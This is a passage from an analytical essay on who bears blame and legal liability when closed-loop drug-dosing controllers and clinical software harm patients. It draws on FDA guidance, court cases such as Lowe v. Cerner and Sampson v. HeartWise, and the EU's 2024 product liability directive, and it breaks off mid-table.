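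She formally has control because she can take over the pump at any moment, but she can use that control only if she notices the problem. The FDA lists four ways automation makes it harder for her to intervene. Complacency would make her watch less carefully because the machine has usually been right. Automation bias would lead her to believe the reading of 70 without checking it. If she loses situational awareness, she no longer has a clear picture of how much drug the patient has received. Through skill degradation, she may be slow to choose a rate herself after years of leaving the dose to a controller.

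A second closed-loop system controlling the patient's blood pressure could hide the problem further. It would respond to the fall in pressure by giving more vasopressor, and the low-pressure alarm might never sound. The FDA warns about this kind of masking and recommends that manufacturers study how loops that may run together affect each other. The anaesthetist deserves a good part of the blame if the monitor displayed a poor-signal warning for four minutes and she ignored it, but little if there was no warning.

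**The hospital** has no control during the five minutes but a lot beforehand. It chooses the device, trains the staff and decides whether the anaesthetist has other duties during the operation. The FDA wants the labelling to name the sensor models and software versions that work with the controller, so a hospital that connects a different monitor has knowingly left the tested conditions. In its guidance, the FDA also suggests letting trainees experience automation failures in simulation, including failed warnings. A hospital whose training only explained the controls would have a weak defence.

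**The controller's manufacturer** is answerable because it could have foreseen that noise of this kind would affect some patient, even if it could not have known which patient or when. The FDA held a public workshop on closed-loop devices in critical care in 2015, so the subject was not new in 2023. The manufacturer wrote the formula and could have tested it against false readings, either in a full computer simulation or with the real pump connected to a simulated patient. It could also have made the controller freeze the integral term, which takes very little code.

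The FDA recommends that a manufacturer that relies on users to notice a danger and step in provide test results showing that they can do so. The manufacturer in this case might reply that its manual told users to watch for interference, but that instruction is not evidence that they can.

**The sensor's manufacturer** knows most about how the BIS reading responds to noise, but it may not know that its monitor is driving a pump. The FDA points out that a sensor can be accurate enough to stand alone but not for use in a closed loop. A person who sees an odd reading can look at the patient before acting, whereas the formula adds propofol without that check. If the company sold the monitor only as a display, the controller's manufacturer was responsible for checking whether it was good enough for automatic control. If the company sold it for automatic control and promised to flag bad signals,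 it shares the blame for a missing flag. It would also share the blame if it had weakened the noise filter in a software update and told nobody, although the FDA expects the controller's manufacturer to have its own process for spotting such changes.

On these facts, the controller's manufacturer deserves most of the blame, because it was best placed to both foresee and control the risk. This would change if the sensor had reported a perfect signal throughout, or if the hospital had switched off a warning.

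### How well people watch a machine

The blame the anaesthetist deserves also depends on what an attentive person could have done. Attention is a weak point even without automatic dosing. According to *User Perceptions of Different Vital Signs Monitor Modalities During High-Fidelity Simulation*, inaccurate awareness of the situation causes two-thirds of the anaesthetic complications that end in permanent brain damage or death. The most common failure is failing to perceive the relevant information.

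In its comments on the draft FDA guidance, the American Society of Anesthesiologists argued that operating rooms would be a particularly safe place for closed-loop systems because an anaesthesia provider is always present. This is a good reason to expect that low blood pressure can be treated at once, but a weaker reason to expect that the faulty reading will be noticed, because the provider may believe the same false number that the pump is responding to.

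Two small simulation experiments are relevant here. *Comparison of the Effects of Automated and Manual Record Keeping on Anesthetists' Monitoring Performance* tested 20 anaesthetists in Hong Kong.

Participants took over anaesthesia for a simulated leg amputation for 45 minutes, during which the patient had pain from the tourniquet, the tourniquet was released, and the patient then bled. Some participants kept the anaesthetic record by hand, while others had software that kept it for them. Accuracy on the vigilance test was 56.7% in both groups, and those with the software reported a lower workload (34.2 against 46.7). The study was too small to settle whether situation awareness differed. The software kept records and gave no drugs, so the result suggests only that automating record-keeping does not obviously reduce attention. The low accuracy in both groups is more relevant to the constructed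 case than the lack of a difference between them.

In *Fluid resuscitation based on dynamic predictors of fluid responsiveness* (2011), Rinehart, Alexander and colleagues had 20 anaesthetists manage a simulated patient who lost two litres of blood in 20 minutes. A week later the anaesthetists repeated the case, but a closed-loop system secretly controlled the fluids and their own fluid orders had no effect. The system responded to the bleeding significantly earlier than the anaesthetists had. This is evidence for automation when the system's input is accurate.

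Neither experiment measured how long anaesthetists took to notice that a drug controller was acting on a false reading. Knowing this would help a lot in judging whether a five-minute delay is negligent or normal. The FDA recommends that manufacturers design their user tests to detect complacency and automation bias, and warns that simulations may miss errors that appear only in real use.

### A gap in responsibility, or blame on the wrong person

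Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that some machines leave nobody to blame. Normally, the manufacturer passes control to the operator through a manual that specifies what the machine will do. The person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns as expected and sets fire to the house, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes. When a machine keeps learning during use, its rules change after it leaves the factory. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then predict its behaviour, so blaming either would be unjust. Matthias thinks this responsibility gap will grow because society will not give up such machines.

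The controller in the constructed case does not fit this argument, because its formula is fixed and the manufacturer could calculate its response to any series of readings. Matthias himself attributes every error in a conventional program of this sort to the programmer. AsisTIVA is a little closer to his learning machines, since it refits its dose curve to each patient as readings come in, and noise could distort the fit. But it refits the curve by a written rule, so anyone with the rule and the readings could repeat the calculation. A neural network that changed its own dosing from one patient to the next would fit the argument much better.

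Even then, Matthias requires too much foresight before a manufacturer can be blamed. A manufacturer can be to blame for releasing a learning controller with no upper limit on the dose, even if it can't predict which patient the controller will overdose. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a machine without properly advertising its dangers. He adds that there may have been no safer alternative, but in anaesthesia a written rule or a person at the pump is a safer alternative. Habli and colleagues take a more moderate view of learned systems. They think that nobody involved fully meets the two conditions, and would extend moral accountability to developers and safety engineers while continuing to collect safety evidence after release.

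Elish (2019) has the opposite worry, that people will find someone to blame too easily. *Moral Crumple Zones* compares the human operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When an automated system fails, the nearest person takes the blame despite having had little control, and the technology keeps its reputation.

One of her examples, the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, also began with a bad sensor reading. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them pulled the nose up, the plane stalled, and it hit the Atlantic four minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew the tubes could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane. Elish acknowledges that the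 pilots made a fatal mistake, but argues that the design, the training and years of monitoring an autopilot had made it more likely.

Unlike the controller in the constructed case, the autopilot detected that its readings were bad, so the crash illustrates the risk of fallback modes. A controller that detects noise and switches to manual can leave an unprepared anaesthetist with the problem, and with the blame if she handles it badly. The FDA says the device should show why it switched, how much drug it has given and how the vital signs have changed, and that designers should allow for the time a person needs to react.

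Blame does not always fall on the operator. The Therac-25, a radiation machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s while its screen showed technicians that no dose had been delivered. Press reports blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the technicians could not see the fault and investigators had spent months on the case before it became public. The anaesthetist is more exposed to blame than those technicians because she had other monitors and could have questioned the reading. Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how often it happens.

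Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, apply a similar argument to English law. An injured patient can sue a doctor for negligence, and the doctor's employer pays. This is usually easier than proving a defect in an opaque product, but the court must still find the doctor at fault. They mainly discuss software that makes recommendations, and suggest that it should instead show the likely effect of each treatment and let the doctor and patient decide. That could not work for a closed-loop system, which is meant to spare the clinician from making such decisions every few seconds or minutes.

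The worry is still largely a prediction. Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) illustrates it with hypothetical patients, such as a woman who bleeds after her doctor follows a program's advice to raise her warfarin dose, and says that real claims may take years to appear. Medical Protection defends doctors against claims, so it has an interest in shifting liability to others, though its argument may still be right. The UK health department responded that NHS Resolution was drafting guidance on liability and AI, according to Healthcare Management's *Clinicians 'unfairly exposed' to costly AI negligence claims*.

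### Sharing responsibility and accepting it beforehand

One reply to both worries is that several parties can be responsible for the same harm. One party's blame need not reduce another's, so the controller's manufacturer can still be at fault even if the anaesthetist ignored a warning. The danger is that each party will blame the others, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. Sharing responsibility works only if somebody establishes what each party did.

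Who is to blame for an overdose and whether the patient receives compensation are separate legal questions. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that blame matters even when the patient is compensated, for two reasons. A lawsuit harms a clinician professionally and personally even if the employer pays, and a developer that never has to pay has little reason to improve its product. The paper adds that professional regulators can remove poor clinicians but that software companies face no comparable control. This difference is smaller for closed-loop devices, since a regulator such as the FDA can refuse to approve them.

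Another reply is to assign responsibility in advance, as the FDA did for Sedasys. Before the first operation, the sensor's manufacturer could agree that the sensor will flag a bad signal within a stated number of seconds, and the controller's manufacturer could agree that the controller will return to a safe rate when it receives the flag. The hospital could agree to train staff for the handover, and the anaesthetist could agree to check the patient whenever the alarm sounds. However, a powerful party can use such an agreement to push duties onto a weaker one. A contract might, for example, make the anaesthetist responsible for detecting all interference without giving her any means of detecting it. She should answer only for duties that she has the time, training and information to carry out.

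Some people see no new problem, because senior doctors already answer for trainees they cannot watch constantly. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* describes a legal version of this, in which the program counts as a subordinate and its supervisor or the hospital answers for its negligence. The review also says the developer should be liable when an autonomous tool causes harm despite correct use. A closed-loop system fits both descriptions, since it changes doses by itself while a doctor supervises.

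The comparison with trainees holds for accountability, because the anaesthetist is accountable to the patient whoever was at fault. It is less convincing for blame. A senior doctor can ask a trainee why she raised the propofol, and a good trainee will mention that the reading looks odd. The proportional-integral formula cannot flag a doubtful reading unless somebody has built in a signal check. People also don't usually blame a senior doctor for every mistake a trainee makes, only for those that better supervision would have prevented.

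### What the log must record

An overdose like this could easily go unreported, because blood pressure often falls during surgery, the BIS returns to normal after five minutes, and the anaesthetist may never suspect the pump. A log that held only the BIS and the propofol rate would be misleading. It would show the BIS rising to 70, the controller giving more propofol and the BIS falling back to 50, which looks like the controller working well.

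The FDA recommends that devices record system variables and settings, changes of mode, the number of adjustments, and everything the clinician enters or overrides. It also asks for any other information needed to find the root cause of a failure. In this case, that would have to include the following:

| Log entry | Question it would settle |
|---|---|
| Raw brain signal and signal quality, alongside the BIS | Was the 70 noise, or was the patient waking up? |
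| Target, proportional term and integral term | Why was the rate still 120 after the reading recovered? |
| Rate ordered and rate delivered | Did the pump add an error of its own? |
| Alarms, changes of mode and the information on screen | What could the anaesthetist have known? |
| Button presses and manual changes | What did she do, and when? |
| Blood pressure, heart rate and other drugs | Could the overdose have caused the injury? |
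| Model and software version of each component | Had a recent update changed the noise filter or the formula? |

The devices' clocks also need to match. If the monitor's clock is two minutes ahead of the pump's, the record could show the propofol rising before the BIS did, and investigators might suspect the wrong company. This is a risk when the sensor, controller and pump come from different manufacturers. For devices that work together, the FDA refers manufacturers to a separate standard on forensic logging.

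The FDA also recommends that the labelling explain who has access to the log. If only the controller's manufacturer can read it, the company with the most to lose from an adverse finding controls the evidence. The hospital should be able to export a complete copy itself, in a form an outside engineer can read, before the device overwrites the log.

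## Court cases over clinical software that harmed patients

In the United States and England, patients seeking compensation usually claim negligence. A patient must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it by falling below the standard the law requires, and so caused her damage. Anaesthetists clearly owe this duty to the patients they treat, so most disputes are about breach and causation.

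US courts generally compare a doctor with a reasonably competent doctor in the same specialty, relying on expert witnesses. English courts use the *Bolam* test of 1957, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same. In *Bolitho* (1997) the House of Lords added that a judge can reject that body's opinion if it does not withstand logical analysis. If many competent anaesthetists would have trusted the false BIS of 70 in the hypothetical overdose, *Bolam* helps the anaesthetist. She could still lose under *Bolitho* if none of them would have had a good reason to ignore the steady heart rate.

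A patient who sues over an overdose must show that it more likely than not caused the injury, which can be hard. Suppose that 4 in 100 similar patients would have a heart injury after the operation anyway, and the overdose raises that to 6 in 100. The chance that the overdose caused any one of those injuries is 2 in 6, or 33%. On those figures alone, all six patients would lose, including the two whom the machine harmed. If the overdose raised the figure to 9 in 100, the chance would be 5 in 9, or 56%, and all nine could prove causation. Evidence about the individual patient, such as when her blood pressure fell, can change these probabilities.

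A hospital is liable for its employees' negligence at work and for its own negligence, such as buying an unsuitable monitor or training nobody to use it. Most hospital doctors in England are employees of the National Health Service (NHS), so the patient sues the NHS organisation. Many American doctors work for separate practices, so the patient may have to sue both the practice and the hospital.

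In a product liability claim, the patient sues the company that made or sold the product. Most US states allow strict liability, so the patient must prove a defect but not carelessness, though Virginia requires negligence. In England, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for products that are less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. The Act covers a syringe pump with built-in software, but it is less clear whether it covers software supplied on its own. The European Union's new directive makes clear that such software is covered in its member states.

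### Lowe v. Cerner: an oxygen monitor ordered for the wrong day

On 5 April 2016 Alexandra Booth, a surgeon at Virginia Hospital Center, removed the gall bladder of Michael Taylor, who was 25 and had sleep apnoea. She wanted an oximeter on his finger all night, with an alarm in case his oxygen fell. At 4:34 pm she ordered continuous pulse oximetry through the hospital's Cerner software, choosing "daily" from one menu and "once" from another. Choosing "once" moved the start to 10:00 the next morning, a default the hospital had set to suit its pharmacy, but the screen still showed 4:34 pm.

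The true start time appeared on a second screen, where Booth had to approve her orders. But the oximetry order was the last of 30, and the screen showed details of only the first few unless she scrolled. She could sign all the orders together, and she did so without seeing the new time. Nobody monitored Taylor's oxygen overnight. Nurses found his vital signs normal at 5:01 am but missed the check due at about 9:00. At about 10:30, Booth found him unresponsive. He has brain damage and cannot walk or bathe by himself.

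Taylor's grandmother, Ruby Lowe, sued the hospital and Booth's employer, which settled. She separately sued Cerner for $50 million. The trial judge gave Cerner summary judgment, which ends a case before trial because no reasonable jury could find for the other side. In November 2022 the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia, overturned that decision two to one.

In *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation*, Judge Barbara Keenan (2022) wrote for the majority that a plaintiff in Virginia can show that a design was careless by reference to government standards, industry standards or the reasonable expectations of users. Cerner's software had a federal certificate for "safety-enhanced design", but this did not defeat the claim, because Lowe relied on industry standards and user expectations. One of her experts applied a usability protocol from the US standards institute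 and found that the first screen gave "Inadequate Feedback About Automation". Another applied an industry standard of "forgiveness", meaning that software should help users avoid mistakes and recover from them. Booth testified that a competitor's software had not behaved as Cerner's did.

Cerner had also been warned in 2009, when a doctor at another hospital complained that the software had moved a patient's medication to the following day. Cerner responded by showing the start time in a brighter colour at that hospital. Keenan held that a jury could conclude from this that Cerner knew of the danger and should have warned other users, including doctors as well as the hospitals that bought the software.

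The trial judge had faulted Lowe's experts for failing to rule out mistakes by the surgeon, the nurses and the hospital, but Keenan held that they did not have to. Under Virginia law, an injury can have several causes, and each negligent party is liable for it. To avoid liability on this ground, Cerner would have to prove that someone else's negligence was the only cause and that its own had not contributed "in the slightest degree".

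Judge Wilkinson, dissenting, thought that Lowe had sued Cerner only for its money. He noted that staff had used the software for six years without mishap. They had missed a separate request from the anaesthetist for the same monitoring, gone five and a half hours without checking Taylor's vital signs, and failed to query a start time inconsistent with two of Booth's other orders. Boranian (2022), a lawyer writing on the Drug and Device Law blog, also points out that the software's confirmation screen displayed the right time.

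These facts show that other people were careless, but the first screen was still misleading. The six years without an accident are better evidence for Cerner, but they may only mean that earlier delays did no harm or that nobody traced them to the software. The 2009 complaint shows that the problem had happened before. The ruling has limited force because it is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts, and because the court decided only that a jury could hear the claims.

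Much of this reasoning would also apply to a closed-loop system. In the hypothetical overdose, the integral term keeps the infusion too high after the BIS reading has recovered, so the machine is again acting on a value that the user cannot see. A slow reaction by the anaesthetist would not by itself clear the manufacturer of liability. A manufacturer that had fixed the noise problem for one hospital would also struggle to explain why it had not told the others. But causation would be harder to prove, because blood pressure can fall during surgery for many reasons, whereas both sides in Lowe's case agreed that continuous monitoring would have prevented the injury.

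In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the FDA's strictest form of review, blocks most state-law claims that a device should have had a safer design or label. Cerner's ordering software did not have this approval, but the dosing machine Sedasys did. A patient injured by a machine like Sedasys would therefore generally have to show that the company had broken the FDA's requirements.

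### Sampson v. HeartWise: a screening program and its licence

In August 2015, Joshua Sampson, 29, went to a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, to find out whether he had inherited the heart defect that killed his father. The clinic offered up to 31 tests under licence from HeartWise. Clinic staff took the measurements and sent them to HeartWise in Texas, where employees entered them into software that labelled each result normal or abnormal. No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the results. His ultrasound covered only the heart's main pumping chamber, and one of the clinic's doctors later testified that nobody had interpreted the images before Sampson died.

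The report labelled the ultrasound measurements normal. A nurse practitioner in effect declared the patient healthy, according to his mother. He collapsed and died 17 days later of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle.

His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors for wrongful death, alleging negligence and fraud. The trial court gave all of them summary judgment. The Alabama Supreme Court's opinion of May 2023, available as Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, reversed part of that:

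| Defendant | Negligence | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| HeartWise | Claim fails | Claim can continue |
| Clinic | Claim can continue | Claim fails |
| Two doctors | Claim can continue | Not alleged |

The negligence claims against the clinic and doctors survived because the trial court should not have granted summary judgment on negligence when these defendants had never asked for it.

The negligence claim against the software's developer, HeartWise, failed, but the fraud claim survived. The court used HeartWise's licence to work out which tasks belonged to the company, including entering the data correctly and having accurate protocols in its software. Alicia Sampson had not alleged that HeartWise failed at either of these. She accused it of misreading scans and missing a diagnosis, but reading scans and making diagnoses were the doctors' job. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield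 from AI mistakes*, writes that the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. This account omits the fraud claim and gives only part of the reason the negligence claim failed.

On appeal she argued that HeartWise had designed the program badly, but her complaint had not alleged this and her experts had not testified to it. Her own cardiologist blamed the clinic for using a program designed for people in their fifties on a 29-year-old. The court also said that her allegations concerned medical care, which Alabama's malpractice statute governs, and both sides agreed that the statute did not apply to HeartWise.

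The fraud claim concerned HeartWise's advertising. Sampson's mother testified that the family had probably looked at the company's website together before booking, and the majority thought a jury could infer that the website had helped persuade him. Justice Cook disagreed, because Sampson had written on the clinic's form that he heard about it from his sister. The fraud claim against the clinic failed because Sampson saw its sign and brochures only after he arrived for the tests. The court did not decide whether any of the advertising was false.

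A manufacturer of closed-loop systems would gain little by copying HeartWise's licence. HeartWise supplied a report that a doctor could question before acting, whereas a pump may deliver the drug before anyone can object. The court also treated the software's accuracy as the developer's responsibility, which would cover a bad dosing formula. A patient who alleged negligent design from the start, with an expert's support, would have a much stronger case than Alicia Sampson did. A fraud claim would rarely help, since patients seldom choose their anaesthetic pump and could not show that an advertisement had changed their decision. A hospital that used AsisTIVA for heart surgery, which PMDA excluded from its intended use, would be in a similar position to the clinic in Albertville.

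### Counting the cases and testing jurors

Two appeals are too few to show how courts usually treat clinical software. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, searched US court decisions and found 51 cases of physical injury involving software. Some concerned systems for managing care, like Cerner's, some concerned doctors who had relied on software for a decision, and others concerned programs inside devices such as surgical robots. The count is a poor measure of how often software injures people, because many claims settle without a written judgment, as Lowe's did against the hospital, and unnoticed errors don't lead to lawsuits.

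Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults to each judge a doctor in one of four invented cases where a patient came to harm. The AI recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended non-standard care, they were not similarly lenient towards a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care. Participants seem to have given weight to the AI's advice as well as to normal practice.

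Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, told 1,334 US adults about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. These are the percentages who thought that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care:

| Missed finding | AI also missed it | No AI | AI found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50.0% | 56.3% | 72.9% |
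| Lung cancer | 63.5% | 65.2% | 78.7% |

Participants blamed the radiologist considerably more for disagreeing with a program that turned out to be right. Agreeing with a program that was wrong gave the radiologist little protection, and the small differences in blame from the group with no AI could be due to chance. Telling participants the program's error rate could reduce the blame.

The percentages do not predict verdicts, because real jurors hear witnesses and deliberate together. In England, a judge decides these cases without a jury. The scenarios also differ from closed-loop dosing, in which the anaesthetist does not accept or reject each dose. The closest equivalent is a logged alarm that the anaesthetist did not act on. Jurors would probably judge this much as the mock jurors judged the radiologist who overruled a correct AI, even if the same alarm had sounded falsely ten times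 that morning.

### Who should pay: the positions in 2026

Bettelheim reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. The AMA also wants AI companies to be required to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. If doctors are required to use a particular product and it makes a harmful error, the AMA would hold hospitals, insurers and technology vendors responsible.

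In 2023 the AMA had asked for less, promising to seek limits on doctors' liability that adhered to "current legal approaches to medical liability", according to Medical Economics. Part of its argument is that a doctor may be unable to check what went into a recommendation. For example, a program can suggest a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results. The AMA's Jesse Ehrenfeld, an anaesthesiologist, told TechNation that it "seems misguided" to place all the liability on the end user.

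Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how their systems perform, because hospitals have difficulty finding flaws in opaque systems. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, has asked the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices with generative AI and to avoid monitoring requirements that ignore a product's actual risk. These positions concern regulation and do not settle who should compensate an injured patient.

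*The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, on a "standoff" between hospitals and leading AI companies over responsibility for software that acts by itself. He says the hospitals are responsible for now. He sees a possible sign of change in the malpractice insurance obtained by Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah.

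A hospital and a software vendor can agree in advance who will pay if a patient is harmed, using an indemnity clause, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses. Suppose a jury awards a patient $10 million and assigns 70% of the fault to the vendor and 30% to the hospital. Without a clause, the vendor would normally pay $7 million. If the hospital had agreed to indemnify the vendor against all claims from clinical use, and a court enforced the agreement, the hospital would bear the full $10 million. The patient would receive the same amount, but the vendor would have less reason to fix its software. The AMA's liability framework, which divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems, targets vendors' indemnity clauses, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*.

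NHS Resolution, which runs the schemes that pay negligence claims against the NHS in England, has guidance on AI, last updated in September 2026. The schemes cover care that involves AI in the same way as other NHS care, even when staff use AI outside approved processes while treating patients as part of their job. They do not pay to defend criminal charges of gross negligence.

NHS Resolution thinks it "far more likely" that patients will bring negligence claims against the treating organisation than against the developer. This is plausible, because patients already know which hospital treated them and the hospital has cover for such claims. The prediction does not mean that the hospital deserves more of the blame.

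A hospital needs a suitable contract to recover money from a manufacturer. NHS Resolution advises organisations to require the manufacturer to hold enough indemnity cover and to agree on a clear way to recover the cost of a claim. An organisation that agrees to carry the risk itself may take on extra liability. Organisations should also keep records of which tools and versions they were using at any given time.

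NHS Resolution says that clinicians should always check an AI result before making a clinical decision. An anaesthetist can do this with a recommended dose, but a closed-loop system adjusts the dose automatically. In that case, a court could more sensibly ask whether the anaesthetist had followed her training and the device's approved use, and whether she had disregarded a known limitation. NHS Resolution lists both among the likely areas of dispute.

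### Liability for the party best able to prevent harm

According to Tanner, the AMA argues that accountability should lie with the party best placed to understand a tool's risks and to prevent or reduce the harm. Economists similarly argue that because liability gives people a reason to spend money on safety, it should fall on whoever can prevent the most harm for the least money. The US judge Learned Hand expressed the underlying idea as a formula in 1947. Omitting a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss.

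In an invented example, hospitals use a controller in 500,000 operations a year. Electrical noise causes a serious injury in one of every 250,000 operations. Each injury costs $2 million, so the expected loss is $4 million a year. A signal check would cost the manufacturer $500,000 once and prevent 90% of the injuries, saving $3.6 million a year. Extra training at 400 hospitals would cost $10,000 per hospital, or $4 million a year, and prevent half of the injuries, saving $2 million a year. The manufacturer should add the check, but the training would cost more than it saves.

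Taylor's case is less tidy, because several people could have prevented his injury cheaply:

| Party | Cheap precaution |
|---|---|
| Cerner | Show the changed start time on the first screen |
| Hospital | Stop applying the pharmacy's default time to monitoring orders |
| Surgeon | Scroll to the end of the list before signing |
| Nurses | Check vital signs at 9:00 and query the delayed start |

Cerner was arguably best placed to prevent the harm, since changing its screen would have protected patients at every hospital that used it. But the nurses' check would also have caught breathing problems unrelated to the software. If only Cerner could be liable, the other parties would have less reason to take care. Virginia avoids this problem by making every negligent contributor liable. The ability to prevent harm is therefore a good basis for dividing damages among the parties, but a weak argument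 for giving any of them complete immunity.

The AMA's condition that the doctor used the product as intended could also leave doctors less protected than it appears to. Manufacturers largely define the intended use, so if a manual told users to watch for interference, the manufacturer could argue that a doctor who missed it was not using the device as intended.

Patients could also lose out under the AMA's proposal. If an FDA-approved pump overdoses a patient, the new law might bar her claim against the anaesthetist, while *Riegel* blocks most claims against the manufacturer. Compulsory insurance would not solve this, because a liability insurer pays only when the company it insures is liable. She could still sue the hospital, but she might get nothing if it had done nothing wrong.

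The AMA's case is strongest when a hospital makes a tool compulsory, because the doctor can no longer take the simplest precaution of declining to use it. The hospital should then answer for using the machine on unsuitable patients or with too few staff. But the hospital still cannot fix the dosing formula, so making the tool compulsory is no reason to reduce the manufacturer's share of the liability. It also does not excuse an anaesthetist who ignores a clear alarm, unless the hospital has forbidden her to take over from the machine or given her so many other patients that she cannot.

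If a rule applied only when doctors were formally required to use the machine, a hospital could easily avoid it by calling the machine optional and then staffing its operating rooms on the assumption that everyone uses it. Courts would have to ask whether a doctor could really have refused to use it.

An injured patient's simplest option is to claim against the hospital and let it recover the manufacturer's share, as NHS Resolution's advice on contracts would allow. The patient then does not have to work out who was best placed to prevent the overdose, but must still prove that the hospital or its staff were negligent. That may be impossible if the only mistake was in the manufacturer's formula.

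## The European product liability rules applied to an overdose

If the only mistake was in the manufacturer's formula, the patient needs a claim against the manufacturer. In the European Union she can bring one without proving that the company was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive, makes such claims easier to win. Each member state must pass its own law to achieve what the directive requires.

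In the hypothetical overdose, the patient receives 17.5 mg too much propofol because electrical noise pushes her BIS reading 20 points too high for five minutes, and she suffers a heart injury. Suppose this happens in a German hospital that buys the controller new in March 2027. No court has yet applied the new rules, so the outcomes below are interpretations of the text rather than settled law.

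### Old pumps and new pumps

The new rules apply to products placed on the EU market after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still govern those placed on the market earlier. The original text had "after 9 December", which left products placed on the market on the 9th under neither directive, until the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the date back by a day. The relevant date is when the manufacturer or importer first supplied that particular pump in the EU, so two identical pumps in neighbouring operating rooms can fall under different rules.

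A patient injured by an older pump does not have to prove carelessness, but she has to prove the defect and the causal link without the new right to see the manufacturer's evidence or the new presumptions. If the faulty software came separately from the pump, she may also have to argue about whether the software was a product. Claims expire ten years after the product reaches the market, so the old rules could matter until December 2036. An older pump may come under the new rules sooner if a software update changes it so much that the law treats it as a new product.

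Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers at the firm Reed Smith, reported in September 2026 that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had written the directive into national law and that twelve other member states had drafts. They found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Austria still had only a ministry draft in early December. If a country misses the deadline, a patient there cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company. The court must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the patient may be able to claim her loss from the state.

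### Who counts as the manufacturer

The directive resolves the dispute over software by classing it as a product, whether it comes inside a pump, as a download or as a cloud service. The software's developer counts as a manufacturer.

The patient can sue the company that made the controller or put its name on it. She can also sue the maker of a defective component, such as the BIS monitor. If both are liable, she can claim the full amount from either, and they can settle their shares afterwards. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. This would apply if Nihon Kohden sold AsisTIVA in the EU.

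Liability is less clear if the hospital bought the monitor separately. The controller's manufacturer is liable for a defective component only if it supplied the component or consented to the connection, and recommending certain brands does not by itself count as consent. Listing compatible monitors in the manual might not, then, make the manufacturer liable for a fault in one of them. It could still be liable for a defect in the controller, because a court must consider how other equipment will foreseeably affect it. A controller that cannot handle a noisy signal from the monitor may be defective even if the monitor is also defective.

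A hospital that only uses the controller is not liable under the directive. It would become the manufacturer of a modified controller if its engineers raised the gain without the original manufacturer's consent and this created a risk the company had not assessed. It could then avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part its engineers had not changed. A hospital that builds a controller for its own use is also a manufacturer, even if its services are publicly funded.

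The anaesthetist's mistakes do not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. A contract in which the hospital agrees to bear all the losses does not reduce it either, though the manufacturer could use the contract to recover money from the hospital later. The manufacturer can ask for a reduction if the injured person was at fault, but an unconscious patient rarely will be.

### What makes a controller defective

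A product is defective if it is less safe than "a person is entitled to expect" or than the law requires. The court considers what the public at large can expect, not what the individual patient expected. Expectations are especially high for life-sustaining medical devices.

A manual that tells anaesthetists to watch for interference does little to protect the manufacturer from liability, because a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The manufacturer must also allow for foreseeable human behaviour, including mistakes caused by "a lack of concentration". This fits an anaesthetist who trusts a false reading after watching a controller work correctly for hundreds of hours.

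The patient cannot win merely by showing that a better product exists. A controller that takes thirty seconds to detect noise may still be safe enough even if a competitor's takes ten.

### Getting the evidence

To get documents from the manufacturer, the patient must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. She could do this with the anaesthetic record and an expert's opinion that the propofol rate rose while her heart rate and blood pressure showed no sign that she was waking. The court can then order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence, such as the dosing formula, test results and reports of similar incidents. It can also require the manufacturer to present this evidence in an understandable form, so 40,000 unexplained log entries might not be enough.

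The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who attends a hearing. A European court could keep a controller's settings from the public, as PMDA did with most of AsisTIVA's, while letting the patient's expert examine them.

These disclosure rules bind only the parties to the claim. If the patient sues the manufacturer alone and the hospital holds the only complete log, she needs another way to get it. EU data protection law entitles her to a copy of her medical records, but the hospital may dispute whether that includes every internal value in the controller.

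### When the court presumes a defect or a cause

The patient normally has to prove the injury, the defect and the causal link between them. The court must presume one or more of the last two in these situations, though the manufacturer can rebut any of the presumptions:

| The court presumes | When |
|---|---|
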